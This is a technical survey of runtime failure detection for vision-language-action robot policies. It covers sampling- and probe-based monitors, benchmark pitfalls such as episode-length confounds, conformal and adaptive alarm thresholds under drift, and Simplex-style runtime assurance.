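The method needs only successful episodes, 50 per simulated task or 10 per real task. Its main drawback is the extra sampling. Römer and colleagues used small policies trained for single tasks, whereas VLAs are much larger. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that generating ten samples instead of one took π₀ about 1.5 times as long on a desktop graphics card. π₀-FAST, a version that outputs actions as a series of tokens, took 2.2 times as long.

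FAIL-Detect, which Xu and colleagues published in 2025, also works without failed episodes. It learns which observations are common in successful episodes, and its preferred score measures how improbable a new observation is rather than comparing actions. It therefore detects failures by checking for unfamiliar inputs. It scores each moment separately. Römer and colleagues found that scoring single moments led to alarms in most successful episodes, and that summing scores over a recent window greatly reduced these false alarms.

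Disagreement among a policy's sampled actions is of little use when the policy is consistently wrong. If the arm always reaches for the spot where the bowl stood in training, every sample may point to that same spot, even when the bowl is no longer there.

### Consistency between successive plans

If a policy outputs a chunk of ten actions and the arm executes only five before the policy runs again, the last five actions of the old chunk and the first five of the new one cover the same moments. When a task goes normally, these overlapping actions should roughly match.

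Suppose the old chunk would place the gripper at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 millimetres over the next five steps, and the new one at 10, 6, 2, −2 and −6. The two chunks differ by 12 millimetres on average. VLA-FAIL divides this by the range of positions in the new chunk, here 16 millimetres, to get a score of 0.75. Because of the division, a 12-millimetre mismatch scores higher during a slow, precise movement than during a fast one.

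A single change of plan is often harmless, so VLA-FAIL smooths the score to prevent false alarms, though this also delays real ones. Each smoothed score is a tenth of the new value plus nine tenths of the previous smoothed score. A single mismatch of 0.75 therefore raises the smoothed score by at most 0.075, and ten in a row raise it from zero to about 0.49.

An earlier monitor, Sentinel, draws many samples at each policy call (its developers used 256) and compares the overlapping parts of successive sets. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes this check as meant for erratic behaviour, with a vision-language model added to look for a lack of progress. VLA-FAIL uses only the chunks the policy already generates. Adding it and the Mahalanobis distance raised the time per policy call from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π₀.₅ and from 136 to 139 milliseconds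 for X-VLA, another VLA.

Seligmann and colleagues tested both policies on six real tasks, with about 80 episodes per policy and task. They scored the monitors by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if a monitor finds most failures and most of its alarms are correct. When π₀.₅ worked with blocks, plan consistency scored 0.95, feature distance 0.73 and the combination 0.81. When X-VLA worked with a drawer, the scores were 0.83, 0.90 and 0.91 respectively. Plan consistency worked best when the arm made jerky movements, and feature distance worked best when the policy kept retrying an action or fell back on a default movement. The combination often scores lower than the better of the two monitors, but an operator can't know beforehand which one will be better.

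These scores are hard to compare across tasks because the score for random guessing equals the share of episodes that fail. A score of 0.95 is far above chance if a tenth of the episodes fail, but only slightly above it if nine tenths do.

How well plan consistency detects failures also depends on the policy. Gu and colleagues tested Sentinel's consistency score with ten samples on LIBERO tasks held out from training and tuning the monitors. Its AUROC was 0.853 for π₀-FAST but 0.479 for π₀, no better than guessing. The check is impossible if the robot executes every chunk in full, as the two-armed robot with chunks of 25 did, because successive plans then don't overlap. It can also miss a robot that stops halfway or carries out the wrong instruction, since its plans may match throughout. A vision-language model that judges progress could catch such failures, but it is slow and usually recognises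 an error only after it has happened.

### Probes trained on the policy's internal features

A probe is a small network that makes predictions from a policy's internal features. To build SAFE, Gu and colleagues ran VLAs on a range of tasks, saved the last-layer features from every policy call and labelled each episode as a success or failure. The probe learned to give high scores throughout failed episodes and low scores throughout successful ones. Nobody has to mark when an episode went wrong, but the probe also learns to give high scores to the early part of failed episodes, when nothing may have been wrong yet.

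The approach relies on failures in different tasks producing similar features. A plot of π₀-FAST's features gives some support for this. Features from failed episodes of different tasks clustered in the same region, and in one episode the features moved into that region after the robot dropped a pot.

The better of two SAFE probes had an average AUROC of 0.78 on tasks absent from its training data, across four combinations of policy and simulator, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. The probe took less than a millisecond per call. Collecting the data is the larger burden. For the real-robot test, the team collected 30 successful and 30 failed episodes for each of 13 tasks, or 390 failures. A robot that fails once in a hundred attempts would need about 39,000 attempts to produce that many, and provoking failures can damage the robot or its surroundings.

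VLA-Scope's failure predictor combines internal features with simple statistics about the commands so far, such as how much successive movements differ and how often the gripper switches between opening and closing. Its AUROC for predicting failure in the 1,400 changed episodes rose from 0.685 after 10 actions to 0.850 after 60. A SAFE probe trained on the same episodes reached 0.806 after 60 actions. VLA-Scope's AUROC fell to 0.791 without the internal features and to 0.834 without the command statistics, so the features already contained most of the predictive information in the command statistics.

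A probe can stop working when engineers replace the policy, because the new weights may produce different features for the same scene. Jadhav and colleagues tested a probe of this kind, and it ranked failures little better than chance after a switch of task and policy. Some newer methods train on deliberately altered images and instructions, as SAFECAST does, or keep learning after deployment.

### Small changes to the policy's weights

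Instead of sampling several actions from one policy, a monitor can compare slightly different versions of it. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, add small random changes to selected weight matrices and leave the input alone. A matrix W becomes

W + (σ / √d) · ABᵀ,

where A and B are narrow random matrices, d is the number of inputs to W, and σ sets the strength of the change. The original policy and four altered copies receive the same observation and the same noise, and the monitor calculates the variance of their actions. The robot executes only the original's actions.

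The idea is that training constrains the policy's behaviour in familiar situations, so small changes to the weights should make little difference there. For a brown box, the five versions might place the gripper at 99, 100, 100, 100 and 101 millimetres, with a variance of 0.4. For an unfamiliar box, they might place it at 85, 92, 100, 108 and 115, with a variance of about 116.

Lee and Har tested the perturbation method with π₀.₅ on 6,000 episodes from LIBERO-PRO, in 12 suites that combined LIBERO's four sets of tasks with changes to positions, surroundings or objects. The method's AUROC averaged 0.866, compared with 0.814 for the variance of five sampled actions, which it beat in every suite. FIPER's entropy score averaged 0.843 and beat the perturbation method in 6 of the 12 suites.

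Action sampling did worst on the suite of grocery tasks in which the objects had moved. It scored 0.484 there and entropy scored 0.428, so neither was useful. The perturbation method scored 0.640, which is better but still weak.

The method raised its alarms later than action sampling did, after 55.7% of the episode on average compared with 49.3%. Those averages cover different suites, because Lee and Har left out of each method's average any suite in which it caught too few failures or flagged too many successes. On the ten suites that counted for both methods, the figures are 56.8% and 49.3%, so the difference in suites does not explain the delay. But each average covers only the failures that the method caught, so some of the extra delay could come from failures that sampling missed.

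In a test with a real arm, Lee and Har trained the policy to pick up a green cup and then gave it a black one. Over 50 episodes, the perturbation method's AUROC was 0.862, and that of a check for unfamiliar observations was 0.948. The same kind of check had averaged only 0.736 in the simulated suites. Unfamiliarity may be a good sign of failure when there is one task and one kind of change, but it is less dependable across many tasks.

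The method needs no training or failed episodes to calculate its score, but choosing σ took 20 successful and 10 failed episodes with the green cup. The best value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm, where 0.3 lowered the AUROC to 0.40. The altered copies also have to run alongside the original, although a single copy already gave an average AUROC of 0.852 in simulation.

### When a clock looks like a failure predictor

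A simulated episode usually ends when the robot succeeds, while a failing one runs until the time limit. Failed episodes are therefore longer, and any score that grows with time will separate them from successes. The VLA-Scope experiment, in which each episode ended at success or after 220 actions, shows how strong this effect can be. The last column gives the false-alarm rate, the share of successful episodes flagged, for a monitor that ignores the robot and raises an alarm after a fixed number of actions.

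| Actions so far | Successes still running | Failures still running | False-alarm rate of a clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 751 | 649 | 100% |
| 90 | 598 | 649 | 80% |
| 120 | 226 | 649 | 30% |
| 160 | 25 | 649 | 3% |
| 200 | 7 | 649 | 1% |

A timer that raises an alarm after 160 actions would catch every failure with a false-alarm rate of 3%. It works because nearly all successful episodes have ended by then, so its results look better than those of most monitors described above even though it doesn't predict failures. Jadhav and colleagues found the same on their simulated bowl tasks, where elapsed time alone flagged every failure with a false-alarm rate of 10.1%.

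This problem is easy to miss because a monitor's score can depend on elapsed time even if the monitor has no clock. If it adds up its scores from the start of an episode, the total is usually higher in a longer episode. Römer and colleagues found that such running totals did much better on tasks where failures lasted far longer than successes, and raised their alarms very late.

Taking the highest score in an episode has a similar, weaker effect. Suppose a meaningless score has a 1% chance of spiking at each policy call. It will spike at least once in about 10% of successful episodes with 10 calls, and in about 20% of failed episodes with 22 calls. Lee and Har used the highest score, so their AUROC values may be somewhat too high for all the methods they compared. Episode length can't fully explain their results, since sampling still did no better than chance in the suite with moved groceries.

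One remedy is to compare all episodes of a task only up to the length of the shortest successful one. A monitor that only measures elapsed time then gives every episode the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Jadhav and colleagues cut episodes this way and report that SAFE's evaluation did too. Comparing scores after a fixed number of actions also works if no episode has ended by then, as in VLA-Scope's results at 10, 30 and 60 actions. Zhu and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.982 at the end of each episode, but by then most failed episodes had run far longer than the successful ones.

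A time limit can still be a useful safeguard. If the warehouse arm normally shelves a box in ten seconds and has not finished after thirty, it is probably stuck. But a monitor described as predicting failure should do better than the time limit, and should do so early enough that successful attempts are also still in progress.

### How early an alarm must come

Most tests measure how much of the episode has passed when the alarm comes. Römer and colleagues combine this with accuracy. A failure caught after 30% of the episode earns 0.7 points, and the final score is the average of two numbers, the mean points per failure and the share of successful episodes with no alarm. FIPER scored 0.65. This is a modest margin, since a monitor that ignored its inputs and raised an alarm at the start of every episode would score 0.50.

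VLA-FAIL's timing measure weighs detection speed against the share of alarms that are correct. If 90% of episodes fail, a monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every episode is right 90% of the time and has a perfect detection time. Seligmann and colleagues chose not to mark when each failure began, because a policy may recover by retrying and any starting point would be arbitrary.

Earlier alarms usually mean more false alarms. After 60 actions, VLA-Scope's risk score was above its threshold in 71% of the episodes that later failed and 13% of those that later succeeded. Counting any crossing during those 60 actions as an alarm raised these figures to 84% and 51%. A robot that stops at the first alarm would therefore have a false-alarm rate of 51%, even if a report gives only the 13% figure.

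Jadhav and colleagues counted an alarm as early if it came sooner than the shortest successful episode of that task took to finish. Their monitor without further learning caught 39% of failures early on LIBERO's ten long tasks. They note that an early alarm doesn't show whether anyone could still have prevented the failure.

For a robot in service, an alarm must come early enough for a response to work. Suppose the warehouse arm has 20 seconds for each box, and a box starts to slip three seconds into an attempt and falls 0.4 seconds later. If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to lower the box onto the belt, the alarm must come within 0.1 seconds of the first slip. An alarm at 3.3 seconds would score well in a benchmark that measures detection time as a share of the episode (17%), but the box would still fall. If the gripper instead closes on empty air, an alarm at 10 seconds is late by that measure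 but still leaves time for another try.

The monitor's own delay counts against this deadline. If the policy runs every half second and the monitor averages its last five scores, as the perturbation method does, the average takes 2.5 seconds to consist entirely of scores from after a change. Such a monitor may detect an arm that keeps missing the box but will probably react too late when the box slips.

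Gu and colleagues came closest to testing this. They had people mark when the failure happened in each failed episode, or when someone should have stepped in, and SAFE's alarms sometimes came before that point. Whether those alarms were early enough depends on how long the person or the arm needs to respond, which can't be measured from recorded episodes.

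## Keeping alarms calibrated as conditions change

To use a risk score to stop a robot, someone must choose the threshold at which it stops. Suppose the warehouse operator accepts a false alarm on one in ten of the boxes that the arm would have shelved correctly. A threshold that gives this rate in May may give false alarms on three in ten by November, because dimmer light can raise the scores of successful episodes as well as failed ones.

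### Setting a threshold from past successes

Engineers can use conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold for a failure monitor. They usually take n successful episodes held out from training and record the highest risk score in each. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest of these scores, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 19 successful episodes and a target of 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the six highest peaks are 0.57, 0.58, 0.59, 0.61, 0.66 and 0.81, the threshold is the second highest, 0.66. Now the arm shelves another box under the same conditions. The new episode's peak is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, and it exceeds 0.66 only if it ranks in the top two. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 2 in 20, or 10%. This holds however the monitor computes the risk score.

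A lower target false-alarm rate requires more successful runs for calibration. With eight, the peak score of a new successful run exceeds all of theirs with probability 1 in 9, or about 11%, so no threshold taken from those peaks can guarantee a rate of 10%. That target requires at least nine. For recorded runs of real robot arms, Jadhav and colleagues had only five calibration runs, so they set the target to 50% and reported no false-alarm rate.

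The 10% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of 19 episodes that the engineers might have collected. Any one set has a 58% chance of giving a true false-alarm rate of 10% or less, and an 8% chance of giving one above 20%. With 199 episodes, the true rate would usually lie between about 6% and 14%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, because the calculation uses no failed episodes. A monitor that produced random scores would also have a false-alarm rate of 10%, but it would catch only 10% of failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier failure monitors for VLAs typically have this one-sided guarantee. Engineers can instead set the threshold from failed episodes, so that the monitor misses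 at most 10% of new failures. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) develops conformal methods for robot warning systems that can bound the miss rate in this way. Setting the threshold from failures leaves the false-alarm rate unbounded, and engineers have to collect failed episodes first.

Both guarantees require exchangeability, meaning that the new episode was equally likely to appear at any position among the old ones. Drift breaks this condition. If the 13 lower peaks in the example were all 0.55 or less, and dimmer light then added 0.1 to the peak of every successful episode, the six highest peaks would all exceed the 0.66 threshold and about 30% of successes would raise an alarm.

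### How false alarms crowd out true ones

Whether staff can trust an alarm also depends on how often the robot fails. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the share of alarms that are true:

share of true alarms = π · d / (π · d + (1 − π) · f),

where π is the share of episodes that fail, d the share of failures that the monitor detects, and f the false-alarm rate.

Suppose the arm handles 1,000 boxes and fails on 100 of them, and the monitor catches 80% of the failures.

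| | False-alarm rate 10% | False-alarm rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 80 | 80 |
| False alarms | 90 | 270 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 47% | 23% |

When the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 30%, the share of alarms that are true falls from almost half to less than a quarter. The share is even lower for a more reliable robot. If only 10 of the 1,000 boxes fail, the monitor raises 8 true alarms and 99 false ones at the 10% rate, so 7% of its alarms are true.

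Drift can also hide this loss of calibration. If failures rise from 100 to 300 per 1,000 episodes while the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 30%, the monitor raises 240 true alarms and 210 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct rises slightly, from 47% to 53%, even though a successful episode is now three times as likely to trigger an alarm. To check whether the threshold still works, an operator has to track the false-alarm rate among successful episodes rather than the share of alarms that are correct.

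### Letting the threshold move

Adaptive conformal inference corrects a threshold from its recent errors. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed it for predictions made one after another, such as the next day's volatility of a stock. Each prediction is a range that should miss the true value in a share α of cases. The method adjusts the level αₜ used to calculate the range:

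αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the last range missed and 0 if it did not. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next range, and a hit raises αₜ slightly. The step size γ determines how fast the range adapts. A large step responds quickly to change but also makes the range jump about when nothing has changed.

Gibbs and Candès proved that the average error rate over T predictions differs from the target α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ), where α₁ is the starting level. The bound requires no assumptions about the data, so it holds under any drift. But it covers only the average, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the standard one. For example, a method that missed 100 times in a row and then made 900 predictions without a miss would meet a 10% target exactly.

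Jadhav and colleagues adapt this rule to failure alarms in a method called Streaming Failure Forecasting. After each successful episode, the threshold τ changes as follows:

τ ← τ + 0.05 × (1 − 0.1) if there was a false alarm,

τ ← τ − 0.05 × 0.1 if there was none.

With a step of 0.05 and a target false-alarm rate of 0.1, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and each successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. If the threshold starts at 0.70, one false alarm raises it to 0.745, and nine successful runs without an alarm bring it back to 0.70.

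The rule doesn't change the threshold after a failed episode, because any alarm in that episode was correct. This matters most when failures are common. If 40 of 100 episodes failed and the rule updated after every episode, its target would be 10 alarms per 100 episodes, enough to catch at most a quarter of the failures. When the team tried this on the simulated tasks they had used to design the method, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29% of failures. With updates only after successes, it flagged 94% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 8.2%.

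The guarantee holds because the threshold can move only a limited distance. Risk scores lie between 0 and 1, and the threshold can leave that range by at most one step of 0.05, so its net movement is at most 1.05. If N successes include F false alarms, the net movement is 0.05 × (F − 0.1N). Dividing 1.05 by 0.05 shows that F can be at most 21 above or below its target of 0.1N, so the false-alarm rate can differ from 10% by at most 21/N. After 100 successes, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 31%, which is too wide a range to help an operator much. After 1,000 successes, it must be between 7.9% and 12.1%.

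The same calculation applies to any stretch of N successes, so the guarantee is not useful for a brief condition. The threshold can also overshoot. If a smear on the lens pushes every score close to 1, seven false alarms in a row raise the threshold from 0.70 to 1.015, where even a failing episode cannot set off an alarm. After a technician cleans the lens, the threshold needs 63 successes without an alarm to return to 0.70.

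In the team's simulations, false alarms averaged 8.2% to 8.9% across the sets of tasks, compared with 8.2% to 23.2% for the earlier probe, SAFE, which has a fixed threshold. The rate was slightly higher, at 10% to 12%, in the first 20 episodes after a change. It rose to between 19% and 37% when dim light and recoloured objects were combined. One likely reason is that the threshold had few chances to adjust, because each condition lasted only 60 episodes. On one set of tasks, where the failure rate was 78%, only about 13 of those were successes.

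### Relearning which episodes are risky

Moving the threshold cannot fix a monitor that no longer scores failures higher than successes. If a failing episode scores 0.5 and a successful one 0.6, every threshold that catches the failure also flags the success. Streaming Failure Forecasting therefore changes the scores as well as the threshold.

Its monitor is a small network that reads the policy's internal features. Engineers train it before deployment, in the simulations on 140 episodes under normal conditions. Its hidden layers then stay fixed and turn each observation's features into a list of numbers z. The last layer multiplies these by weights θ and adds them up to give the risk score. After each episode e, the method chooses new weights that minimise

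Σₖ ρᵉ⁻ᵏ · average (yₖ − θ · z)² + a · |θ − θ₀|²,

apart from a tiny stabilising term. The sum runs over all episodes k so far, and the average over the policy calls in each. The outcome yₖ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and ρ, at 0.999, gives slightly less weight to older episodes. The last term pulls the weights towards their original values θ₀, and a sets how strongly.

To see what a does, suppose the monitor has a single weight, originally 0.2, and z is always 1, so every episode scores 0.2. After ten failures in a row, ignoring the discount for age, the new score is (10 × 1 + 10 × 0.2) / 20 = 0.6 if a is 10, but only about 0.27 if a is 100. A large a keeps a few odd outcomes from distorting the monitor's scores, but it also slows learning.

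Refitting one layer takes little memory or computation. The computer stores running totals, which take about a megabyte, instead of old episodes, and the monitor needs about 2 milliseconds per policy call on one core of a small robot computer. An earlier version trained the whole network continuously, but its hidden layers barely changed and it never clearly outperformed a monitor that did not learn.

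Jadhav and colleagues fixed all settings before testing the method on five sets of simulated tasks with SmolVLA. The lighting, objects, camera or wear changed every 60 episodes, with no signal to the monitor. The table gives the AUROC from the 21st episode after each change. The frozen monitor is the same network, but it is never updated. "Detect and reset" retrains the network on recent episodes when a statistical test detects drift. "Unfamiliarity" is the Mahalanobis distance from successful episodes recorded before deployment.

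| Test tasks | Frozen | Detect and reset | Streaming | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.736 | 0.663 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.748 | 0.805 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.802 | 0.796 |
| Spatial, new seeds | 0.719 | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0.756 |
| Spatial, second policy | 0.663 | 0.632 | 0.656 | 0.629 |

Streaming Failure Forecasting beat the frozen monitor on four of the five sets, by 0.02 to 0.05, though three of the five share the same bowl tasks. On LIBERO-10, which the team had named in advance as the main test, the 95% interval for the gain just reaches zero. The method flagged 48% of failures there within the length of the shortest successful episode, compared with 39% for the frozen monitor, and raised fewer early false alarms.

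The unfamiliarity score, which needs no outcomes, did better than the streaming monitor on LIBERO-Goal. In a later check, the consistency of successive action chunks ranked failures better than the streaming monitor on three of five sets, about equally well on one and worse on the other. An operator with access to action chunks might gain as much from changing the risk score as from updating it.

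Detecting drift and then resetting the monitor did worse than doing nothing on every set. The drift test often reacted late, as described earlier, but even resetting the streaming monitor's last layer exactly when conditions changed lowered its AUROC by 0.02 to 0.09. Much of what a monitor learns about failures in good light evidently still applies in dim light, and a reset discards it.

The evidence from real robots comes from the 434 recorded runs of four VLAs mentioned at the start. After an unannounced switch of task or policy version, the streaming monitor's AUROC averaged 0.656, compared with 0.536 for the frozen one, and it was higher for all four VLAs. Both monitors scored 0.53 in the first ten runs after a switch, but by runs 21 to 30 the streaming monitor had reached 0.71 and the frozen one was at 0.51.

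These figures come from replayed recordings, so no alarm ever affected a robot. Operators also usually know when they have changed the task or installed a new policy, so the more relevant comparison is with a monitor retrained from scratch at the switch. That monitor reached 0.613, which leaves an advantage of about 0.04. The gain also depends on a, which was set to 10 for the main results on real runs. With a = 100, the value the team had chosen for three of the five simulated sets, the average gain over the frozen monitor fell from 0.12 to 0.04. An AUROC of 0.656 also means that the monitor still rates a successful run as riskier than a failed one about a third of the time.

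Constant learning can also make a monitor perform worse when nothing changes. On the real task the monitors had trained for, before any switch, the streaming monitor scored 0.56, the frozen one 0.62 and SAFE's probe 0.68. A few dozen outcomes added more noise than information. In simulation, the drop in score before the first change was between 0 and 0.04. For a robot that does one task in a controlled room, a frozen monitor may be the better choice.

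### Late, wrong and hidden outcomes

All this assumes that someone correctly records how each episode ended. In the warehouse, staff would often discover a badly placed box only at the end of a shift, or not at all. Jadhav and colleagues simulated such problems by changing the outcomes used to train the last layer.

| Problem with the outcomes | Change in AUROC, simulation | Change in AUROC, real runs |
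|---|---|---|
| Five episodes late | −0.008 to +0.006 | −0.021 |
| Half missing | −0.022 to +0.003 | −0.060 |
| One in ten wrong | −0.020 to −0.005 | −0.014 |
| One in five wrong | −0.038 to −0.006 | −0.036 |

Late outcomes did little harm. Missing outcomes hardly mattered in simulation, where each condition lasted 60 episodes, but removed about half the benefit of learning on the real runs. When a fifth of the outcomes were wrong, most of the benefit disappeared on several sets of tasks. These errors were random, and systematic errors could be worse. For example, if software judges success from the same camera that has slipped, it may repeatedly record a badly placed box as a success, and the monitor may then learn to treat such episodes as safe.

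The researchers gave the faulty outcomes only to the last layer, so the results do not show how such errors would affect the threshold, which could be harmed more. Suppose 400 of 1,000 episodes fail, the monitor flags 80% of them, and one outcome in ten is recorded wrongly. The records then show 580 successes, of which 40 were really failures, and 32 of those 40 raised an alarm. The rule counts these 32 correct alarms as false. To keep recorded false alarms at 58, or 10%, it must raise the threshold until only about 26 of the other 540 successes set off an alarm. The true false-alarm rate is then about 5%, and the higher threshold misses more failures.

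A more basic problem is that if the arm stops at every alarm, nobody finds out whether it would have shelved the box. The only successes recorded are then from episodes without an alarm, and each one lowers the threshold by 0.005. After 100 of them, the threshold has fallen from 0.70 to 0.20, and the arm stops for almost anything. The formal guarantee does not prevent this, because it holds only if the outcome of every episode is known.

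One remedy is to let the robot carry on after some of its alarms, chosen at random. Jadhav and colleagues simulated this with half the alarms, and the last layer lost at most 0.02 in AUROC. The threshold would also need correcting, because if half of the false alarms stay hidden, a rule that holds the recorded false-alarm rate at 10% lets the true rate settle at about 18%. Counting each episode that continued after an alarm twice removes this bias. But ignoring alarms at random is acceptable only if a failure would do little harm, such as dropping a box of towels. Where a person might be in the way, the robot has to stop, and someone has to judge afterwards whether the alarm was justified.

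### Preparing the monitor for change

Engineers can also expose a monitor to altered conditions before the robot enters service. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) does this with SAFE. SAFE's threshold varies over the episode, staying a fixed margin above a typical score for successful episodes at that moment. Conformal prediction sets the margin. *SAFECAST* adds episodes with extra objects in view or reworded instructions to the data used to train the probe and set this margin. On a real arm, it also uses cluttered backgrounds and new objects. The policy runs again under each altered condition, so its movements and features change as well as its inputs.

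The team measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and averaged it over nine target rates from 10% to 90%.

| | π₀, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | π₀, real arm | π₀-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Alarm in every episode | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

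SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four tests. But for π₀ on the real arm, a monitor that raised an alarm in every episode would have had a higher F1 score than either. This suggests that SAFECAST missed many failures there, though it does not make such a monitor useful, because indiscriminate alarms produce a high F1 score when most episodes fail. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that the method may not help with changes that the altered episodes don't include, and that it restores no formal guarantee.

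An alarm calibrated on a mix of conditions can meet its target false-alarm rate on average but miss it in each condition. If half the calibration episodes come from bright light and half from dim light, an alarm with a 10% target can have a false-alarm rate of 2% in bright light and 18% in dim light. In a warehouse whose lamp has permanently dimmed, the rate would then be 18%.

Podolinsky and colleagues designed the monitor VLA-TuG to bound false alarms and missed failures together. When training its probe, they cut each failed episode off at the mistake, because later features mostly show what a failed attempt looks like. They set the threshold with a procedure called Learn-then-Test, which checks many candidate thresholds against held-out successes and failures. It keeps only those for which the data show, with 90% confidence, that false alarms stay below a set limit and that the monitor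 catches at least a chosen share of failures in time. If no threshold passes, the procedure returns none.

The team ran 14 experiments on simulated tasks with several false-alarm targets. For targets of 15% to 50%, the procedure found no acceptable threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14, depending on the target. When it found one, both limits always held on tasks the monitor had trained on. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of the cases where the procedure had found a threshold, while the conformal methods used by earlier monitors met it in at most 21% of runs.

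This comparison favours VLA-TuG in two ways. The conformal methods always return a threshold, so their percentages include the difficult runs for which VLA-TuG returned none. They also guarantee only an average rate. Even on familiar tasks, one of them met the target in only 57% to 71% of runs, but this is close to the 58% calculated above for 19 episodes and does not indicate a fault. The samples are also small, and 86% is six of seven runs. VLA-TuG's refusals are still useful, because an operator learns before deployment that the monitor is too weak for the limits they want. On new tasks, even the accepted thresholds often failed, so the 90% confidence does not carry over.

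### Updating predictions of where the robot will go

Some monitors predict the robot's path instead of whether it will succeed, so they can check each prediction moments later without anyone having to record the outcome. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tests this on two simulated cars. A network predicts the car's next five positions. The monitor then calculates the safety margin, which is the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle minus a required distance, such as 0.3 metres from a wall. Five steps later, it compares the prediction with what happened.

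The alarm goes off when the predicted margin is smaller than a threshold. This threshold is the largest amount by which recent predictions overestimated the margin, leaving out roughly the worst 10%, a share that adaptive conformal inference adjusts. For example, a predicted margin of 0.20 metres triggers no alarm when the threshold is 0.12 metres. If added noise makes the car swerve and larger overestimates raise the threshold to 0.25 metres, the same prediction triggers an alarm.

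When predictions get worse, a moving threshold can only make the monitor more cautious. Lin and colleagues therefore also save the episodes the network predicted badly and train extra networks on them. The monitor then picks the network that best fits the car's current movement. The table shows the share of dangerous moments caught, then the share of alarms that were correct.

| | Fixed conformal threshold | Adaptive threshold | Adaptive threshold and retraining |
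|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, five of 21 laser beams missing | 56%, 85% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
| Small car, noisy laser readings | 90%, 79% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
| Race car, five other cars instead of one | 90%, 67% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

With noisy readings or more traffic, the adaptive threshold caught more dangers but raised many more false alarms, which retraining then reduced. With missing beams, adapting the threshold caught no more dangers, and only retraining helped. However, the laser faults affected only the controller that steered the car, while the monitor received the exact positions of the car and every obstacle. A monitor on a real vehicle would probably depend on the same faulty laser, so these results are little evidence of how a monitor would perform when its own sensors have drifted.

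*AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) changes the shape of the predicted region as well as its size. Suppose a side wind pushes a drone up to a metre off its predicted position in one direction, but the error in all other directions stays below 0.2 metres. A circle centred on the predicted position needs an area of about 3.1 square metres to cover these errors, while a rectangle of 1.2 by 0.4 metres covers them with about 0.5. The rectangle leaves more room for a robot that must keep clear of the drone.

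AdaptNC adjusts the threshold at every step using a later method by Gibbs and Candès, from *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), which runs several step sizes at once and gives more weight to those that have worked well. From time to time, AdaptNC also finds where recent errors are concentrated and fits a new shape around them. Using the old threshold with the new shape would cause a burst of errors, which Tumu and colleagues call coverage shock, so AdaptNC replays recent observations with the new shape and recalculates the threshold.

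In three robotic settings, AdaptNC kept to the target error rate with smaller regions than methods that adjust only the threshold. Its long-run guarantee assumes that the changes become smaller over time. This assumption fits a drone that has flown into steady wind better than one whose propeller keeps wearing down.

Training a monitor on dim light in advance can help from the first dim episode, whereas a monitor that adapts during deployment must first collect outcomes. Streaming Failure Forecasting needed more than ten on the real runs before it showed an advantage. An arm that shelves a box every ten seconds collects 20 outcomes in a little over three minutes, so the delay matters little. A robot that unloads one truck a day would take almost three weeks, and the conditions may have changed again by then.

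## Restricting a robot's actions to a safe set

Runtime assurance adds a component between the policy and the motors that replaces or changes any action that would take the robot out of a set of safe states. It can keep a robot arm away from a person, which an alarm can't do by itself. It doesn't require a diagnosis of why the policy produced a bad action, so it can work even when drift affects the policy in ways nobody anticipated. But it enforces only the limits engineers have written down, and it doesn't make the robot better at its task.

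### Handing control to a simpler controller

The classic design for runtime assurance is Simplex, which has three parts (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). A high-performance controller, such as a learned policy, normally runs the machine. A monitor checks the machine's state and, when necessary, switches control to the third part, a simple safe controller. Engineers originally used Simplex to try out new controllers on dangerous machines. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to do the task. On a wheeled robot it may just brake, provided the robot is safe once stopped.

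The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a wheeled robot brings boxes to the warehouse arm at v = 1 metre a second, and its brakes slow it by b = 2 metres per second squared. It needs v²/2b = 0.25 metres to stop, plus 0.1 metres if the monitor and brakes take a tenth of a second to react, so the monitor must switch at least 0.35 metres before an obstacle. If wear halves the braking rate, the robot needs 0.6 metres. If the monitor still switches at 0.35 metres, the robot will hit the obstacle at about 0.7 metres a second. Simplex, which protects against drift in the policy, does not protect against this drift in the brakes.

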